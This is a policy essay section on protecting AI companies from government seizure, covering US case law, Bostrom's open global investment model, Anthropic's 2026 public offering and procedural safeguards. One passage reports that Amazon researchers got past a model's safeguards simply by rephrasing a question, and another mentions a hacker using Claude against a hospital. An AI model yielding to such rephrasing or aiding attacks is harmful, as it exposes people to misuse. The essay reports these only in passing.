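Someone who thinks a pause will probably be necessary should therefore be much more willing to keep development in a few countries than someone who mainly fears a coup. Keeping several companies under common rules is a reasonable compromise between these concerns. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body could approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable model, while the companies kept competing in everything else. The leading company could also be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, so that no company got too far ahead. The companies would lose some control over what they build. Whether that amounted to seizure would depend, as with any licensing scheme, on how much discretion the central body had.

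## Does the risk of seizure favour stronger legal protection for AI companies?

Unlike publishing a model's weights, passing a law to protect AI companies doesn't put a hacking tool on the internet, and Congress can repeal the law if it turns out badly. The possibility of repeal is also the main weakness of legal protection, because a government may break its promise just when it most wants a company's technology. American companies already have a good deal of protection, but most of it requires the government to pay for a seizure and doesn't prevent one.

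### What the law already protects

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most US steel mills and keep them running because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no such power. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, did let the president requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions, and it thought the Act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

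Courts still rely on a separate opinion in that case by Justice Robert Jackson, which divides presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances.
3. If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest.

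Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such disputes. A president who sent officials to take over Anthropic would be in a similarly weak position, since the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expired in 1953. But *Youngstown* gives little protection once the president can point to a statute, and none against a seizure that Congress has approved. Officials in 2026 could mostly point to a statute. They threatened to use the Defense Production Act, whose ambiguities "cut both ways" according to Rozenshtein, and then relied on procurement and export law.

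The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment also covers those seizures, but it only requires the government to pay for them. Owners normally get the market value of what the government takes, and nothing for the damage to the rest of their business. The Supreme Court made an exception in 1949 for the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, which the army had taken over during the Second World War. The owners had no other plant, so their customers went elsewhere, and the Court held that the government owed them compensation for that loss. An AI company that got its business back after a temporary takeover could make the same argument. A company that only had to obey an order would struggle to make it, as Omnia did when it lost its steel.

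Model weights and training methods are mostly trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, which the agency wanted to use to assess competitors' products and to publish in part. The Court held that this could be a taking of data submitted between 1972 and 1978, because the law had then promised confidentiality. After 1978 the law openly allowed the agency to use the data. The Court found no taking of data submitted under those terms, since it considered permission to sell the pesticides a fair exchange.

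This matters for AI companies that show unreleased models to government testers. If the government promises in writing to keep a company's methods secret, the company has a claim when officials pass them to a rival. If a licensing law says from the start that officials may share what they learn, the company probably has no claim. Even a successful claim brings only money, because the Court also held that judges shouldn't block a lawful taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards.

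Patents work in much the same way. The government and its contractors can use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can only sue for reasonable payment. The government can also win concessions just by threatening to do this. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut the drug's price by nearly half.

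Protection against retaliation for speech lets a court stop the government's action rather than only order compensation. Judge Lin blocked the wider measures against Anthropic partly on this ground. But the protection depends on the government's motive, so it doesn't cover a company seized by officials who want its model and say nothing about its opinions.

| Protection | Does it stop a seizure or price it? | What it misses |
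|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown* | Stops it | Any seizure or order that a statute allows |
| Takings Clause | Prices it | Most orders that leave the property with its owner |
| Trade secrets as property | Prices it | Secrets that a company hands over on known terms |
| Payment for patent use | Prices it | Weights and methods without a patent |
| Protection of speech | Stops it | Seizure for any reason other than speech |

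Existing law therefore protects AI companies most strongly against a president confiscating them without Congress, which looks like the least likely form of seizure in the United States. It protects them much less against compulsion, which the government threatened in February 2026 and used in June.

### Deference and delay

The two rulings on Anthropic's blacklisting show how much depends on a judge's willingness to question the military. Lin called the government's case an "empty invocation of national security", while the D.C. Circuit thought such matters called for "more deference", as CCIA reports. Even Lin, the judge most sceptical of the government, rejected the claim that President Trump had exceeded his own authority, while ruling for Anthropic on all its other claims. The rejected claim is the one that most resembles the steel companies' successful claim in 1952.

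Courts are also slow compared with AI development. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* 55 days after Truman's order, which is exceptionally fast. Anthropic got its first provisional ruling after 17 days, Lin's final ruling after 171 and the D.C. Circuit's after 200. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Even if Anthropic had sued on the evening the order arrived and a judge had acted as fast as Lin did in March, a provisional ruling would have come only one day before the government lifted the order on its own.

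If a model leads the field for 90 days, a provisional ruling on day 17 saves most of its value, but a final ruling on day 171 comes long after a better model has replaced it. The company could still seek compensation, but it would have to prove its loss, which is difficult for a product so new. The investment newsletter article *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from Weiss Ratings, notes that customers had only three days with Fable 5 before the suspension and argues that Anthropic's published revenue figures can't isolate what the suspension cost.

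### Giving powerful people a stake

If courts are slow and deferential, a company might try to ensure that the government doesn't want to seize it. This is a large part of Bostrom's open global investment model. One or more listed companies would develop AGI, and investors worldwide, including foreign governments, could buy their shares. A single country might hold up to 20 per cent. Shares with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI.

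Bostrom suggests that the host government promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Leaders would repeat these promises from time to time and, ideally, put them into laws and treaties. The government could still regulate the company, vet its staff and stop it from developing more advanced models until they met safety standards.

Bostrom expects the government to keep its promises partly because influential people would lose money if it broke them. He thinks AI companies need this protection more than arms manufacturers do. A company like Lockheed Martin protects itself by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading its factories across many politicians' districts. An AI company may make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters may blame it for taking their jobs.

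The idea comes from oil and mining companies. In countries with weak courts, they often invite prominent local families to invest alongside them, and they hold assets through companies in other countries. Kennecott went further in Chile. According to the political scientist Theodore Moran, it sold copper in advance to customers in Europe and Asia, then sold the right to collect those payments to foreign banks. Any Chilean government that took the mine would be in dispute with those customers and banks. Chile took the mine anyway in 1971. President Salvador Allende's government deducted "excess profits" worth more than Kennecott's stake, so by its reckoning it owed the company nothing. Kennecott was compensated only in 1974, when it settled with the military government that had overthrown Allende.

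Unlike Kennecott, which feared a foreign government and could ask its own for help, an American AI company mainly fears its own government and has nobody more powerful to appeal to. Its American shareholders can't use investment treaties against the United States either, because such treaties protect only foreign investors.

Some foreign shareholders could seek compensation under a treaty if the US government seized an AI company. The US trade agreement with Singapore requires compensation for expropriation and lets investors take a claim to arbitration. As of 2025, the United States had no comparable treaty with Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. But the Singapore agreement also lets each government take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security. A US government that seized an AI company would cite security, so the agreement's protection is weakest against this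 kind of seizure.

### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The prospectus mentions possible "political backlash" over the company's views on safety (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists nationalisation among the political risks. The shares still closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day.

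| Feature | Bostrom's model | Anthropic after the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | Open to the whole world | Open to anyone who can buy shares on Nasdaq |
| Votes | Widely spread, if possible | 50.1% with the founders |
| Powerful investors | Elites at home and abroad | Amazon, Google and three foreign states' funds |
| Charitable owners | Independent organisations | About 5% in the company's own fund |
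| Government promises | Repeated, and ideally in law | None announced |

Ownership is less widespread than the size of the sale suggests. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered 980 million shares and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. That implies about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered a little over 5 per cent of the company. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), which comes to about 1 per cent of the company. Pension and index funds will probably spread ownership further, but few savers will campaign against a takeover to protect a holding worth a few hundred dollars.

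The large investors have much more at stake. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Several of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and Zinner puts Anthropic's spending commitments, nearly all of them for compute, at roughly $900 billion. A takeover that stopped those payments would anger some of the most powerful companies in America. But suppliers don't much mind who runs a customer, so the government could calm them by continuing to pay.

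Amazon's reported warning to officials about Fable 5 is the best available test of whether a shareholder will protect the company, and the result is discouraging. Amazon may simply have been alarmed that its researchers could get past the safeguards just by rephrasing a question, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first, according to Fortune (2026). But Amazon also sells rival models, so its stake in Anthropic was only one of its interests. A large shareholder that has competing interests, or is worried about safety, may help bring about the intervention that Bostrom expects shareholders to oppose.

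Foreign states have fewer ways to help protect AI companies from seizure. Anthropic's backers include state investment funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Singapore's fund is keeping its shares after Anthropic's IPO (CNA, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*, 2026), and Abu Dhabi's gained a lot from it (Fitzgerald, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, 2026). These governments could complain to Washington about a takeover, but they depend on it for weapons and chips. Foreign ownership can also provoke intervention, as it did at Nexperia.

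A public listing makes it harder to underpay the owners, because the share price gives a court an obvious measure of value. But it doesn't remove the loophole Porcaro found, since the shares that carry control still have no claim on profits.

### Criticisms of open global investment

Some critics say the United States can no longer make a credible promise to foreign investors, especially under President Trump. Bostrom replied that investors still want American assets, and that the interest rate on 30-year government bonds is not high by historical standards. He thinks that if people have lost faith in other American commitments but still trust American property law, a model built on property law becomes more attractive. The bond market is weak evidence of that trust, because it shows that investors expect the government to repay its debts, which a government can do while taking over a company.

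Others object that the model would make founders and early investors extremely rich for building something that might kill everyone. Bostrom answered that they invested under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. A government could still tax them more, for example with an extra 10 per cent on incomes above a trillion dollars, but a rate near 100 per cent would be confiscation. This is a reasonable argument about fairness to investors, but it does less to address the worry about incentives, because the next group of founders would see that taking the risk had made their predecessors rich.

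A third group thinks the model does nothing to stop dangerous AI. Bostrom replied that the company and the government could each veto a dangerous project, but accepted that someone who wants to halt AGI completely should look for a different approach.

Critics also fear that a temporary arrangement would become permanent. Bostrom intends the model for the period before superintelligence, after which people could design something better. But a company that had grown richer than most countries, with owners all over the world and promises from governments, could easily block the redesign.

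### A promise that Congress can repeal

No Congress can stop a later one from changing the law, so a statute promising that the government will never nationalise an AI company would last only as long as a majority supported it. The government can, however, sign a contract that requires it to pay compensation if it breaks that promise.

The leading case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s hundreds of American savings banks failed, and regulators didn't have enough money to pay off the depositors. They persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising accounting rules that let the buyers count goodwill, an intangible asset, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. Some of the buyers immediately fell short of the capital requirements, and regulators seized them. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the government had broken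 its contracts and owed damages. Congress had been free to change the law, but the government had agreed to bear the cost if it did.

An AI company could ask for a similar contract in return for something the government wants, such as early access to new models. In the invented example of when a government gains from seizure, a ten-month lead made a takeover worth 25 points more to the government than buying. A contract that added more than 25 points in damages would make seizure the worse option. It wouldn't deter officials who believed the next model would decide the balance of world power, because control would be worth far more to them than any plausible damages.

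Damages also deter a president less than they would deter a company, because taxpayers pay them and the payment comes late. Glendale Federal, one of the banks in the *Winstar* case, won $909 million in 1999 but, after an appeal, ended up with $381 million in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the rules. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a dollar that arrives fifteen years late without interest is worth about 48 cents, and a president with three years left in office would give it almost no weight.

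### Accountability

The main objection to stronger legal protection is that shielding a company from the state may also shield it from everyone else. Anthropic's prospectus says that under its share structure, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share keeps its majority until fewer than three of the seven founders remain. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but its trustees choose their own successors, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

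Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they generally need about $2 million of shares. Singapore's state fund could do so. Only the government can act for everyone else, including a hospital that lost its records to a hacker using Claude, although the hospital might sue for its own losses.

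Companies have also used protection from expropriation to fight ordinary regulation. In 2011, after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to its Hong Kong company and demanded compensation under an investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of the treaty, but only after four years of expensive litigation. An AI company with a contract that broadly protected it from government interference could make a similar claim whenever a safety rule delayed a model, and a small country or an American state might drop the rule to avoid the cost.

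The objection is decisive against immunity but much weaker against rules about how the government may intervene, because such rules still let the government act if it has evidence and legal authority.

### Narrower protection

Congress could combine four such rules.

| Rule | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative approval | An order lapses unless Congress votes to continue it | Congress may approve in a panic |
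| Fast judicial review | A judge examines the evidence within days | Judges may defer anyway |
| End date | An order expires and needs new evidence for renewal | Renewal can become routine |
| Safety duties | Only companies that meet them get protection | Whoever judges compliance has power over the company |

The effect of requiring legislative approval depends heavily on whether an order lapses or continues if Congress doesn't act. A 1976 law let Congress end a national emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled out such votes in 1983, so Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. If an order on an AI company expired after 30 days unless Congress extended it, the president would need a majority in Congress to keep it in force, instead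 of just a third of one house to sustain a veto. However, a 30-day limit would have made no difference to the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a judge would have to check short orders.

Courts can move quickly when they have to. In January 2025, one month after agreeing to hear the case, the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, largely because it accepted the government's security concerns. Quick rulings therefore don't stop judges from deferring to the government on security. Congress tried to reduce such deference in 1974 by telling judges to decide for themselves whether documents the government wants to withhold are properly classified, but judges still usually accept the government's word.

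It may be better to require the government to justify its orders with reasons and evidence. The law could require officials to explain an order to the company confidentially on the day they issue it, and the order could lapse after two weeks unless a judge with a security clearance found specific evidence of danger. The June order gave no reasons, so a judge would have had nothing to test. Even a deferential judge can notice when the government has no evidence. The order should lapse even if the court causes the delay, so that a slow court can't prolong it.

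These rules would prevent fewer seizures than immunity would, but could still be worth more. In the earlier invented example, a measure that lowered the chance of seizure by 5 percentage points was worth 0.75 points, because one in four of the seizures it prevented would have been an improvement. A procedural rule that lowered the chance by 3 percentage points, but prevented only harmful seizures, would be worth 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 points.

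Tying protection to safety duties would answer much of the objection about accountability. To qualify, a company might have to protect its weights against foreign spies, report serious incidents and let independent experts test its models before release. A company that refused would keep its constitutional rights but lose the faster review and any contract entitling it to damages. A court or an independent body would have to decide who qualified, because an official who could withdraw the protection at will would have a new way to threaten the company.

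In return, the government can also offer to limit AI companies' liability. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, Nolan reports. Nuclear power companies had the same problem until 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act capped their liability for an accident but kept them under licence and made them buy as much private insurance as they could get. A similar bargain could give AI companies cover they can't buy, in exchange for safety duties and a fixed procedure for emergencies. The cap would have to be high, because a company that doesn't pay for the damage it causes has less reason to prevent it.
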